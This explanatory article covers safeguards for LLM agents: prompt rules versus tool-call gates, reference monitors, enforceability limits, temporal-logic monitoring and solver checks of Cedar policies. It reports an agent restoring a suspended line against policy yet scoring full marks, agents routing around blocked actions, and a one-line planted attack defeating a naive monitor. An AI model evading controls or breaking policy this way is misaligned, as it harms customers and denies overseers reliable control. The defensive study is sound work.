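# Explainable and verifiable safeguards for LLM agents

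## Safeguards on LLM agents, and what it means to inspect one

An LLM agent is a large language model that a developer has connected to software tools and runs in a loop. The model reads a task, requests a tool, reads the result, and continues until the task ends. A tool call is a request to run a function, command or service, together with its arguments. A run, also called a "trace" or "trajectory", is the whole sequence of messages, calls and results in one task. Companies use agents for customer support, health care and software development, where a wrong call can move money or destroy records, so developers add safeguards that check what an agent does while it works. Some safeguards are a few lines of code, and others are themselves language models. They differ greatly in how well an outsider can find out why they made a decision or what they will do next time.

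Suppose a furniture shop runs a customer-service agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. The shop requires approval for any refund above $1,000. A customer writes that her $2,000 sofa arrived broken and that a manager agreed on the phone to refund her. The agent looks up the order, finds the sofa, and issues a tool call for a $2,000 refund. Nothing in the run records an approval. The rule applies whether the customer is lying or misunderstood the manager.

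### A rule in the prompt and a rule at a gate

The shop will probably start by writing the rule into the agent's instructions. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, measured how well that works. They put a full written policy into the system prompt (the standing instructions) of agents in three test suites, which covered airline customer service, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant, and counted the runs in which the agent broke at least one rule that a program could have checked. GPT-5 did so in 20% of the airline tasks, 21% of the car tasks and 23% of the medical ones. The older GPT-4o did so in 52% of the airline tasks. When simulated users tried to talk the medical agent into a violation, the figure rose to 62%, and to 78% where the agent had to write its own web requests instead of calling purpose-built tools. These counts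 may be a little high, because the researchers also marked a run unsafe when the agent could not supply the information a check needed. Neither model is current, and newer ones would presumably do better, but a lower rate is little help to a company that must prevent every bad transaction.

Instructions are text that the model reads along with everything else, including the customer's story, so they can make a tool call more or less likely but cannot prevent it. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. The program around the model enforces permission rules, while instructions in the prompt influence only what the model attempts. Anthropic describes the instruction files that developers write for the agent as "context rather than enforced configuration".

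A gate, by contrast, is a control that receives a proposed tool call before it executes and can refuse it. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells one as part of AgentCore, its platform for running agents; AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the release to 3 March 2026. AWS's tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* uses a refund tool as its example. The developer routes the agent's tool calls through a gateway and attaches a rule in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for permissions. The rule permits the refund call when `context.input.amount < 1000`. The gateway allows a request for $500 but refuses one for $2,000, so the refund function never runs. A customer who persuades the model to request $2,000 still doesn't get the refund, because the gateway checks the amount regardless of what the model was told.

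The tutorial's rule differs slightly from the shop's. It refuses a refund of exactly $1,000, which the shop would pay, and it does not account for approvals. To honour an approval, the gate needs a trustworthy way to confirm that one was given.

### The other places a control can sit

A gate is one kind of local control, a safeguard that checks one kind of event at one point. Vendors tend to call local controls "guardrails". The shop could put controls at several other points, and each would handle the sofa refund differently.

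A safeguard could check the customer's message before the agent receives it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one that uses a language model to classify each request as inside or outside the agent's job. Its designers compared four architectures and decided against a specially trained classifier because it performed worse on agents it had not seen in training. Even an accurate safeguard of this kind will let the sofa customer's message through, because handling refunds is the agent's job.

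The shop could also run a judge model, a second language model that reads the conversation or the proposed action and returns a verdict. A judge might detect that the run has no record of the phone call the customer describes, which a comparison of amounts would miss. It could just as easily approve the refund because her story is convincing.

Or the shop could put the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network addresses it can reach. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper on intercepting tool calls, treats sandboxes as necessary but separate from judging the action, because they limit where actions execute. A sandbox could stop the agent from reaching the payment service except through the refund tool, but it would not stop a $2,000 request made through that tool.

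Finally, somebody can check the log after the run. This is too late to stop a refund, but the checker has the complete run, including whatever happened after the refund. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record and reconstruct runs, assigns the blocking of unauthorized actions to checks before execution, and audit and diagnosis to checks after it. A late check is more useful when the action can be undone, as a refund sometimes can.

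A control's position limits what it can do. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) installed controls at different positions around an agent and compared each control's records with what the operating system's kernel observed. Each control covered only the actions that crossed its position. Their design analysis also found that the positions covering the most actions provide the least information about them. A gateway receives the tool's name and every argument, but only for traffic that passes through it. A kernel monitor can register that some process opened a file, but not which tool call or customer was behind it. The test workload exercised four of the fifteen routes they had identified, so much of the map rests on analysis rather than measurement. The basic point hardly needs an experiment, though. If the shop's agent can also run scripts, and a script contacts the payment service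 directly, the gate never receives the call. Toyoda and colleagues count an action as "checked" when it crosses a control, whether or not the control then decides correctly.

### Rules run by a program, and models that judge

Controls differ in how they decide as well as in their position. Hong and colleagues call a control symbolic when a program deduces the verdict from a formal rule (one written in a language with exact meaning), so the same input always gets the same verdict. They call it neural when a trained model reaches the verdict by generalizing from examples. The Cedar gate is symbolic, the input classifier and the judge model are neural, and a check on the log can be either.

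The same researchers went through the written policies of their three test suites by hand to see how much symbolic controls can handle. After they set aside sentences that were not really requirements on the agent, 126 remained, and code could enforce 93 of them (74%). For 88 of those, a simple check was enough, such as whether a ticket belongs to the user, whether a call matches the tool's schema, or whether a fixed confirmation dialogue came first. The other five needed more complex controls that track the order of events or the movement of data.

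The other 33 rules fell into four groups. Some governed tone and manner, some forbade the agent to make things up, and some prescribed the order of a conversation. The rest depended on common sense, like the airline rule against offering compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it", where somebody has to decide what counts as asking. A developer can replace such a rule with a cruder one that code can enforce. For the airline rule, the researchers suggest blocking the compensation tool until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can check that, but it would infuriate customers. The researchers rightly treat the choice between the two rules as an engineering decision.

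The 74% figure calls for some caution because the researchers assigned the labels themselves, and a language model wrote the medical policy, which had the lowest share (34 of 57). All three suites also cover narrow agents with a short list of tools, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for a general-purpose assistant with a browser and a command line.

Neural controls cover cases that rules can't, but their judgments can vary with irrelevant wording. The first *AgentTrust* paper gives the example of Llama Guard, Meta's text classifier, which may judge a command that wipes a whole disk differently depending on the words around it, although the command is always irreversible. A later paper of the same name, *AgentTrust* (2026), adds a judge model to a set of rules. It reports that the judge alone does not beat the rules on exact matches in familiar cases, but argues for including a model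 to handle cases the rule-writers did not foresee.

Real products mix the two. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a single policy can combine conditions on the current call, conditions on what happened earlier in the session, and a score from a content filter. If the shop refuses any refund where the filter reports a high likelihood of manipulation, the program applies the threshold exactly, but the score is a model's estimate. Models can also write the rules, and AgentCore will draft Cedar from an English sentence. Hong and colleagues classify systems that depend on a model to generate their rules as probabilistic. That seems right when the model writes a fresh rule during each run, but too harsh when it drafts a rule once and a person reads and fixes it before deployment. The rule then behaves like any other formal rule, and the remaining question is whether it captures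 what the English sentence meant.

### Explainable, inspectable, verifiable

A control is explainable if it gives a reason for each verdict in terms its reader can follow. It is inspectable if an outsider can read its rules, its code and its past decisions, and re-run them. It is verifiable if someone can prove a stated property of it, or check that property independently. These are different qualities, though people tend to use the words interchangeably because a good control might have all three.

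Suppose the shop's judge model refuses the sofa refund and explains that the customer mentions a manager's approval but the conversation contains no record of one. Any supervisor could follow that explanation. But an outsider has no rule to read except the judge's own prompt, a second run might give a different verdict, and nobody can prove that the judge will refuse the next such request. The explanation is also weak evidence of why the judge refused. Wang and colleagues point out that a model's stated rationale is part of its output, not an observation of the computation behind it. Experiments are needed to tell whether such explanations are faithful, meaning that they name what determined the verdict.

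A readable rule can still be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less" and, a few lines later, the Cedar rule meant to enforce it, with the condition `context.input.amount < 500`. A refund of exactly $500 meets the requirement but not the rule's condition. Properties of Cedar rules can be proved with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exist, and a solver would find the $500 case immediately. But someone has to state the property and run the check, or the error will be caught only if a reader notices it.

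A control can also come with proofs and give no useful reason for its verdicts. AWS reports that it has proved three properties of Cedar's authorizer, the component that combines all the rules into one verdict. The authorizer refuses by default, a forbid rule overrides any permit rule, and the order of evaluation makes no difference. If the tutorial's gate receives the $2,000 request, the one permit rule does not apply, so the authorizer refuses by default. Cedar's documentation specifies that the list of policies that determined the verdict is empty in this situation. The message that AWS documents for such a refusal is that no policy applies to the request. This is correct, but it doesn't tell the agent or the customer that the amount was the problem or that an approval might solve it, and the customer, unlike the shop, can't look up the rule.

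The shop could have Cedar report a rule as the reason for the refusal by permitting all refunds, then forbidding those above $1,000 unless the request carries an approval. But Cedar skips any rule whose evaluation ends in an error. If the approval field is missing from the request, the forbid rule produces an error and is skipped, so the broad permit allows the $2,000 refund. With the original rule, an error would remove the permit and the refund would be refused. Cedar's designers sensibly chose to skip such rules because otherwise one faulty rule could make an application refuse everything, and the authorizer does report the errors to the application. AgentCore's checks on new policies might well catch this mistake, but an error in the version that better explains refusals can allow a refund that should have been refused.

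Hong and colleagues apply "verifiable" to requirements as well as to software. They call a requirement verifiable if one can prove from the agent's actions that the agent complied. An instruction to refuse "anything unsafe" is not verifiable until someone defines "unsafe", and no control can be verified against it until then. Of the 80 security and safety benchmarks for agents that they reviewed, 61% had no stated requirement and another 24% had only vague goals of this kind.

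### From one control to the system

Every proof relies on a trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the proof itself does not check. The shop's gate has a fairly large one. Every refund request must pass through the gateway, and someone must have set the policy engine to enforce its decisions. The amount in the tool call must match the amount the payment service pays out. The approval must come from a supervisor, not from the agent filling in a field. Whoever wrote the rule must have understood it, and Cedar's security guidance makes developers responsible for that. AWS's refund tutorial turns off the gateway's check on who is calling, for simplicity, and advises against doing so in production. A shop that copied the tutorial unchanged would be trusting anyone who found the gateway's address, even though AWS's proofs about the authorizer would still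 hold.

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to evidence and stated assumptions. The shop's top claim might be that its agent never pays a refund above $1,000 without approval. Narrower claims would support it: every refund crosses the gate, the formal rule matches the written one, the authorizer applies the rule correctly, and the approvals are genuine. Each needs its own support, which might be a test of the routes to the payment service, a solver's result, AWS's proof, or a stated assumption. Laying the argument out this way makes gaps visible, such as when there is a proof about the authorizer but no support for the claim that approvals are genuine.

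Suppose the shop has done all of this for the refund gate. The sofa customer comes back and asks for her money in three parts, $700, $700 and $600, and every call passes. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical case in which two agents work independently, each following the spending rules, and together exceed a $100,000 budget. Blocking bad actions may not produce good outcomes either. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which controls blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. This is one experiment, and the reviewers ask for a replication. The shop can have a readable rule, a proved authorizer and a record of every verdict, and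 may still not know whether the system around the gate is safe.

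## What a check can enforce, given what it can see

The sofa customer's three refunds got through because the shop's gate compares each amount with a single limit and keeps no record of earlier calls. A better monitor would catch them. Improving the monitor cannot prevent other failures, because the rule depends on information the monitor never receives or requires something that refusing calls cannot achieve. Computer scientists worked out most of these limits for ordinary programs long before LLM agents existed, and the results apply to agents with little change.

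### The reference monitor

The idea behind the gate goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried more about a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to take control of the system. An LLM agent presents a similar problem, since it has legitimate access to the shop's tools, and anyone whose text it reads may be able to redirect it.

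The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson gives three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter it can get round it. It must run on every attempt, since any code that can skip it becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works.

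Anderson then applied these requirements to a Honeywell system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but not while the operating system was working on the program's behalf, so the machine did not always invoke the check. Counting the operating system itself as the check would not have met the requirements either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. People had also broken into it several times. Anderson considered such break-in exercises weak evidence of security, however, because if the attackers fail, the system's security is still unknown.

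The requirements still distinguish quite well between agent safeguards. A short list of Cedar rules can meet the size requirement. A judge model can't, because nobody knows how to analyse a large neural network completely. The customer can also influence the judge model's check, because her text is part of its input. A script that contacts the payment service directly violates the requirement that the system always invoke the check.

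### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which policies a monitor can enforce if it follows a program step by step and can only stop the program before a step that would break the policy. The monitor sees only one run, so whether that run complies cannot depend on other runs. It doesn't know the future, and the program may halt at any moment, so it cannot let an unacceptable partial run continue on the chance that later steps will repair it. It also has to stop a bad run at some definite step, so every bad run must be recognisably bad after finitely many steps.

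Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. They have the form "this never happens", and nothing later can undo a violation. The term is much narrower than "safety" in everyday use, and a safety property can be about something trivial.

Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. He describes the monitor as a security automaton, a machine that moves between states as the program acts. For this rule, it starts in a state meaning "no file read yet", and reading a file moves it to a second state that has no permitted move for sending a message. If the program is then about to send one, the monitor stops the program.

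The same construction handles the split refunds. The automaton's state is a running total of refunds for each order. After the first $700 refund, another $700 would bring the total to $1,400, above the limit, so the monitor refuses the second refund unless someone has approved it. Schneider saw no practical difficulty in the memory this takes.

He also showed that several monitors running together enforce exactly the conjunction of their separate policies. This explains how the two agents in the hypothetical case can together exceed a $100,000 budget. If one monitor keeps agent A within its limit and another keeps agent B within its own, the pair enforces only those two limits. Neither monitor checks the sum, and adding more monitors of the same kind would not change that. To enforce the combined budget, one monitor has to receive both agents' spending.

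A monitor that can only stop actions cannot enforce obligations, which require that something eventually be done. If the rule is that every customer who pays eventually receives the service, the service might still come later, so there is never a step at which the monitor could tell that the rule has been broken. Schneider's automaton for this example allows the seller to do nothing except deliver once the customer has paid, but the seller can still take no action at all. Similarly, a shop could forbid its agent to close a ticket before sending the confirmation email, which is a safety property. But an agent that crashes or stalls before closing the ticket could satisfy that rule without ever sending the email.

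Some safety properties can't be enforced either. A rule that no customer waits more than 30 seconds is formally a safety property, because the violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. Schneider points out that a limit measured in execution steps would be enforceable, since the monitor can stop the program from taking steps.

Gates on LLM agents usually refuse a call and let the agent try something else, whereas Schneider's monitor ends the run. Schneider found that letting the run continue does not expand the set of enforceable policies. It does make the control more useful. Ruling out extra runs never breaks a safety property, so a monitor that refuses every call enforces every safety rule an organization could sensibly write, but the agent gets no work done.

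### Monitors that hold back or add actions

A monitor with more powers can enforce more. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can suppress a program's action without stopping the program, insert an action the program did not take, or, in the case of edit automata, do both. The paper requires these monitors to be sound, so that whatever gets past them obeys the policy, and transparent, so that they do not change the meaning of a run that was already acceptable.

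In one of their examples, anyone who takes apples from a market must pay for the same number. A monitor that can only stop the run risks an error either way when a buyer takes five apples. If it allows the action, the buyer may leave without paying, and if it stops the run, it may stop an honest buyer who was about to pay. An edit automaton holds the action back until the payment for five apples arrives, then lets both actions through together. If the buyer does something else first, it issues a warning and cancels the purchase.

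An edit automaton can hold back all of a program's actions until the run so far is acceptable, then release them. Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method can enforce any property of single runs, provided the runs end. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extended the analysis to programs that may run forever. An edit automaton can enforce a rule that any program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. It cannot in general enforce a rule that a program eventually closes every resource it opens, because a program may always have one resource open while it closes another. In that case, the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely release the actions it holds.

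In these results, the monitor enforces an obligation, such as an audit, by holding back the program's other actions until the program meets it. The monitor does not make the program perform the audit. If the program never does, the monitor never releases the other actions, and the program has no outside effect. This works only if doing nothing is acceptable, which it probably isn't when a customer is waiting for a refund.

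The bigger problem is that an agent needs the result of each tool call before it chooses the next. The 2003 paper also considers programs in which each action must return a value before the next one, so the monitor has to pass acceptable actions along in step with the program. If such a program can produce any sequence of actions, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties. An LLM agent fits this description closely, because no prior analysis of the model rules out particular sequences of calls.

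Suppose the shop requires a confirmation email with the payment reference after every refund. The monitor can't hold the refund until the email appears, because the agent needs the reference from the refund to write the email. The monitor could insert a standard email if it has the reference and access to the mail service. Ligatti and colleagues give a similar case in the 2005 paper, in which a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the email should not have gone out.

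Edit automata are better suited to coding agents, which can work on a copy of the code. Edits to the copy return realistic results while the real code stays unchanged, and the monitor can wait for the tests to pass before it merges anything. The extra power of edit automata is therefore mostly useful for tasks that can be run on a copy.

### Writing agent rules in temporal logic

The difference between prohibitions and obligations is easier to see in a formal language. Finite-trace temporal logic treats a finite run as a sequence of positions, with events at each. Three operators are enough here. `G p` holds at a position if p holds there and at every later position. `F p` holds if p holds there or at some later position. `O p`, short for "once", holds if p holds there or held at some earlier position.

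Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use a version of this logic to require approval before any destructive action, such as a deletion. In the notation above, and with the approval tied to the object x, the rule is

`G ∀x (Destructive(x) → O Approved(x))`

Suppose a user approves the deletion of record 7, and the agent deletes it and then tries to delete record 8. The rule holds at the first deletion because the approval came earlier, but it fails at the second. A monitor can detect the violation before the call executes because `O` depends only on what has already happened.

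An obligation needs `F`. Huang's telecom example, which comes up again below, includes a requirement to perform a diagnostic after every repair:

`G ∀x (Repair(x) → F Diagnostic(x))`

When the agent repairs something, this formula is not yet true or false. If no diagnostic follows, it becomes false only when the run ends, and by then no call is left to refuse.

A well-written formula can still be useless if the run does not contain the events it mentions. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic, with five general approval rules. On runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so `O Approved(x)` was never true and the rules could only detect risky types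 of action, giving the same verdicts as a list of keywords would have. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work involves moving money, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

Rules that checked where a value such as a payee came from discriminated better. But an attacker who planted a single line in the run could defeat a naive version of the check on 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the value to the lookup that produced it stopped the one attack tested. Memory therefore helps a monitor only to the extent that the agent's counterparties can't write to it.

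### The information an exact verdict needs

Ligatti and colleagues had already noted that a monitor may fail when the policy depends on facts hidden from it. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) states exactly when a checker can always be right. Let z be a situation, either a complete run or a moment of decision within one. Let q(z) be everything the checker receives about z, and f(z) the correct yes-or-no answer. A checker that is always right exists if and only if any two situations with the same q also have the same f.

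To prove this, suppose a checker h is always right, so that h(q(z)) = f(z) for every z. If q(z) = q(z′), then f(z) = h(q(z)) = h(q(z′)) = f(z′). Conversely, suppose situations with the same q always have the same answer. Let h map each possible observation to the answer shared by all the situations that produce it. This h is always right. Huang adds that the argument shows such an h exists but leaves open whether a program can compute it.

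The result is close to obvious, and Huang credits the underlying idea to earlier work on multi-agent systems. It can be used to show quickly that a control can't work, by finding two situations that give it the same input but have different correct answers. For example, if the gate for the shop's refund rule receives only the order number and the amount, its input is the same whether or not a supervisor approved a $2,000 refund, so it can't apply the approval rule exactly. Replacing the Cedar rule with a very capable judge model would not help, because the judge would still have to guess whether the refund was approved.

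### The telecom rule

Huang's main example comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers, in this case those of a phone company. The company's policy forbids the agent from restoring a suspended line whose contract has ended. In one recorded run, the agent looked up a line, received a contract end date that had passed, and restored the line anyway. It still got full marks because the benchmark checked only that the agent had handed the customer to a human.

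Let `Ended(x)` mean that a record returned during the run has shown an ended contract for line x, and let `Exec` mark a call that executes. Huang's first version of the rule is

`G ∀x (Ended(x) → G ¬Exec(restore(x)))`

As written, this is a poor fit for a gate. When the record appears, the formula makes a claim about the whole rest of the run, which nobody knows yet. On completed runs, however, it is equivalent to

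`G ∀x (Exec(restore(x)) → ¬O Ended(x))`

Both versions fail in exactly the same runs, those in which a record shows that a contract ended and the agent later restores that line. The second version can be checked when the agent tries to restore the line, because it depends only on past events. Replacing "executed" with "proposed" turns it into a gate rule that refuses any proposed restoration if a record has already shown that the contract ended. Huang's guarantee for this gate assumes that every restoration call passes through it, that the gate still has the earlier record, and that the state it checked still holds when the call executes.

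An agent can also get around the rule by never looking up the line. It then never receives an ended-contract record, so it can restore the line without breaking the prohibition. The same policy separately requires the agent to read the line's record before restoring it. This requirement can also be written as a gate, and formalizing only the prohibition would leave a large gap, since an agent could still restore the line without checking its record.

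The company presumably cares about the version "never restore a line whose contract has actually ended". Suppose the database lists the contract as current in two runs, but in one of them the contract ended this morning and nobody has updated the database. The gate receives the same information in both runs, but the correct answers differ, so by the proposition no gate can apply this rule exactly. Neither can the agent or a later assessor with the same records.

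A gate that refused every restoration could still guarantee that no expired line is restored, but it would also refuse every customer with a valid contract. A more sensible gate would look up the contract again when the agent tries to restore the line. This narrows the gap between the recorded and the true state, and the guarantee then depends on how quickly the company updates its database.

### The gate, the agent and the assessor

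Huang compares three positions from which someone might check a run. The table applies his account to the rules above.

| Position | Information | Rule it can decide exactly | Rule it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | The run so far and the proposed call | No restoration after an ended-contract record | A diagnostic follows every repair |
| Agent, at a decision | The run so far and its own next call or message | Each action rests on information that nothing has since corrected | A diagnostic follows every repair |
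| Assessor, afterwards | The complete log, sometimes with extra records | Both the restoration and diagnostic rules | No restoration after the true end of a contract |

In this account, the gate and the agent have the same information but can do different things with it. Huang's gate can refuse tool calls but not messages, so it can't stop the agent from telling a customer something that a later lookup has contradicted. The assessor has the most information.

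Real systems don't always fit this ordering. The refund gate in AWS's tutorial decides on far less than the agent has read, while a gate with its own connection to the approvals database would have information the agent lacks. Judging the agent on the assessor's extra records can also be unfair. Four of the twenty rules that Huang checked depend on data about the customer's fault that the benchmark never gave the agent. A violation of one of these rules is evidence of a bad outcome, but not that the agent ignored something it knew.

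### Requirements on several runs at once

Suppose the shop wants its agent to treat identical refund requests alike. A log in which the agent refuses one such request could come from an agent that always refuses them or from one that refuses half of them, so no check of a single run can decide whether the agent is consistent. Requirements like this, which concern a set of runs, are called hyperproperties.

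Huang gives two properties that matter for agents. Repeated-run stability requires that two runs of the same task rarely end in different verdicts. The other requires that when two runs differ in one detail, the decision changes if that detail is the customer's permission and stays the same if it is irrelevant, such as her name. No formula in the logic above can express either property, because each formula describes one run.

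Information leaks pose the same difficulty, as Schneider explained. Whether an agent's reply reveals what is in a confidential file depends on what the reply would have been if the file had been different, and that other reply is not in the log. A monitor can therefore only enforce a stricter rule on single runs, such as the one against sending messages after reading a file. This prevents the leak but also blocks many harmless messages. Monitors that label data and track the labels through a run make the same compromise more precisely.

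Evidence about a hyperproperty has to come from comparing several runs or analyzing the program. The shop can send its judge model the same request a hundred times and count the different verdicts, but this gives an estimate for that request and little more. Stronger evidence is possible for a formal rule, because examining the program that evaluates it can establish that the same input always gets the same verdict. Schneider excluded compilers and theorem provers from his class of monitors because they analyze the program itself and can draw conclusions about all of its runs.

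## Proving properties of the rules with a solver

A gate's rules are short and have exact meanings, so another program can analyse them completely. Before deploying the agent, the shop can use a solver to check whether the rules would allow any request they should refuse. The solver works from the conditions in the rules, so it can cover every combination of amount, customer and caller, which would be too many to test one at a time.

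### From rules to a query

Suppose the shop replaces its refund rule with two. Rule 1 permits any refund up to $1,000. Rule 2 permits a supervisor to make a refund of any size. In slightly simplified Cedar, they are:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 1000 };

permit (principal in Role::"supervisor",
        action == Action::"refund", resource);
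```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and `context.input` holds the arguments of the tool call.

The translation into logic starts with a variable for each relevant fact about a request. Three are enough here. Let `a` be the amount in whole dollars, let `s` be true when the caller is a supervisor, and let `v` be true when the request carries an approval. Rule 1 applies when `a ≤ 1000`, and rule 2 applies when `s` is true. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. The shop has no forbid rules, so the gate allows exactly the requests that satisfy the following formula, where ∨ means "or":

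`(a ≤ 1000) ∨ s`

The shop's safety boundary has not changed: no refund above $1,000 without approval. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", a request breaks it when

`a > 1000 ∧ ¬v`

The query joins the two formulas, to find a request that the rules allow and the boundary forbids:

`((a ≤ 1000) ∨ s) ∧ a > 1000 ∧ ¬v`

The solver looks for values that make all of this true. Since `a` must exceed 1,000, rule 1 can't apply, so `s` must be true. One solution is `a = 1001`, `s = true`, `v = false`, which means a supervisor can refund $1,001 without approval. This is the smallest such amount, but a solver might return a much larger one that is just as valid.

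This counterexample is also an explanation. A shop manager can understand it without knowing any logic, and the supervisor in it points to rule 2. Anyone who doubts it can send the same request to the gate and see that the gate allows it, whereas a judge model's stated reason can't be checked this way.

The obvious repair is to make rule 2 require an approval:

```
permit (principal in Role::"supervisor",
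        action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.approved };
```

The query becomes

`((a ≤ 1000) ∨ (s ∧ v)) ∧ a > 1000 ∧ ¬v`

A request could satisfy the first bracket through rule 1 or rule 2. Rule 1 requires `a ≤ 1000`, which contradicts `a > 1000`, and rule 2 requires `v`, which contradicts `¬v`. The solver therefore reports that the formula has no solution. This proves the property for every amount and every caller the variables can describe.

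A gate that refused every refund would pass the same query, so the shop should also run the reverse query, which looks for requests that the boundary permits but the rules refuse. The repaired rules fail the reverse query. If the sofa customer's approval is genuine but the agent, not a supervisor, makes the request, neither rule applies, and the gate refuses a refund the shop meant to pay. Permitting any approved refund, whoever requests it, fixes this.

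| Rule 2 permits | Allowed, but over the boundary | Refused, but within the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Any refund by a supervisor | Supervisor, $1,001, no approval | Agent, $1,001, approved |
| Approved refunds by a supervisor | None | Agent, $1,001, approved |
| Approved refunds by anyone | None | None |

With the last version, the rules and the boundary are equivalent. The shop may still prefer the second version if it wants a supervisor to make every large refund personally. The solver finds the difference, and the shop has to decide which behaviour it wants.

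### AWS's access policies

The method is older than LLM agents. AWS customers control access to their stored files and other resources with policies made of allow and deny statements. Some customers wrote scripts to look for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard that opens a file to everyone, but these scripts miss problems that arise from how several statements combine. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, a tool AWS built to catch such problems. Zelkova translates a policy into a formula that is true when some allow statement applies and no deny statement does. Users write the limit on what a policy may allow as a second policy in the same language, and the solver checks whether the first policy allows anything the second doesn't.

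In their example, policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and its answers. Policy Y lets everyone read every file in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. The solver correctly proves that Y allows everything X allows, but Y is a bad boundary because it denies the answers only to students. A stranger can read them, along with the class roster. A proof that X stays within Y is of little use unless someone has also examined Y.

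Checking such policies is very hard in the worst case because wildcards can match text of any length. But Backes and colleagues report that, in practice, Zelkova answers 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds and that AWS runs it many millions of times a day.

Most customers can't write a good boundary policy, though. AWS's later service, IAM Access Analyzer, starts from the customer's existing policy instead. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* presents its engine, which uses a solver to summarize a complicated policy as a short list of statements about who has access. According to *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, the abstract of a talk on the service, Access Analyzer then asks customers which of these properties they intended. The equivalent for the shop would be to tell the manager that supervisors can refund any amount without approval and ask whether that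 is right. She would probably notice the problem, even if she would never have thought to write the query.

### Cedar, a language restricted for analysis

AWS designed Zelkova for a policy language that already existed, but it designed Cedar's language and analysis together. To make rules easier to analyze, Cedar leaves out general loops and side effects, and a rule can search only within sets and the hierarchy of groups (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*). Rego, a popular competitor, can express more, but no program can always decide whether two sets of rules in its underlying logic are equivalent.

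Groups caused the most trouble. A user can belong to a team that belongs to a larger team, and no team may contain itself, even indirectly. Without this condition, the solver can return an impossible counterexample in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. But stating the condition for all possible teams makes the solver time out or give no answer. Any one rule refers to only a few groups and users, so stating the condition for those is enough. Every comparison of two sets of rules then has a definite answer in principle, and every counterexample describes a situation that could occur.

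One of their tests shows how much a result depends on the schema, which lists the actions, types and fields that the rules can mention. A developer replaces one rule covering two actions on a code repository, writing and triaging, with two rules that each name one action. The two versions are equivalent unless the schema groups another action under "write", because the old rule covers that action and the new ones don't. Checking rewrites like this took about 45 to 134 milliseconds on three sample applications, fast enough to run on every change. The check also needs to run when the schema changes, because adding an action can invalidate an earlier proof.

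The schema also helps catch the mistake in the shop's earlier forbid rule, which Cedar skipped because the approval field was missing. Before deployment, Cedar's validator rejects any rule that uses an optional field without first checking that it is present. If the schema marks the approval field as optional, the validator rejects the shop's rule. The validator's guarantee applies only to requests that conform to the schema.

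A reviewer has nothing to replay when the solver finds no solution, so the result depends on the solver and on the translation from Cedar into logic. Cutler and colleagues had proved the translation correct on paper. AWS has since released the translator as open source and says it has mathematically proved the translator correct. Such proofs matter because, as Torlak (2026) explains in *SymCert*, small mistakes in the translation can silently make an analysis wrong, and testing rarely exposes them. SymCert is a framework for building such analyses together with proofs that they are correct.

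The program that applies the rules also has to be checked. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of it. One is a model of about 1,700 lines in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs that a computer checks. The other is the production code that AWS runs, which is nearly 15,700 lines of Rust. AWS's proofs about the authorizer, such as the proof that a forbid rule always overrides permit rules, are about the Lean model.

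AWS compares the two versions using random tests, a method called differential testing. Every day it generates millions of rules, data sets and requests, runs many of them through both versions, and looks for disagreements. The generator has to produce inputs that make sense together, because rules and requests generated separately would mostly trigger error handling. AWS also tests the Rust code directly for properties such as whether a rule stays the same after being printed and read back in.

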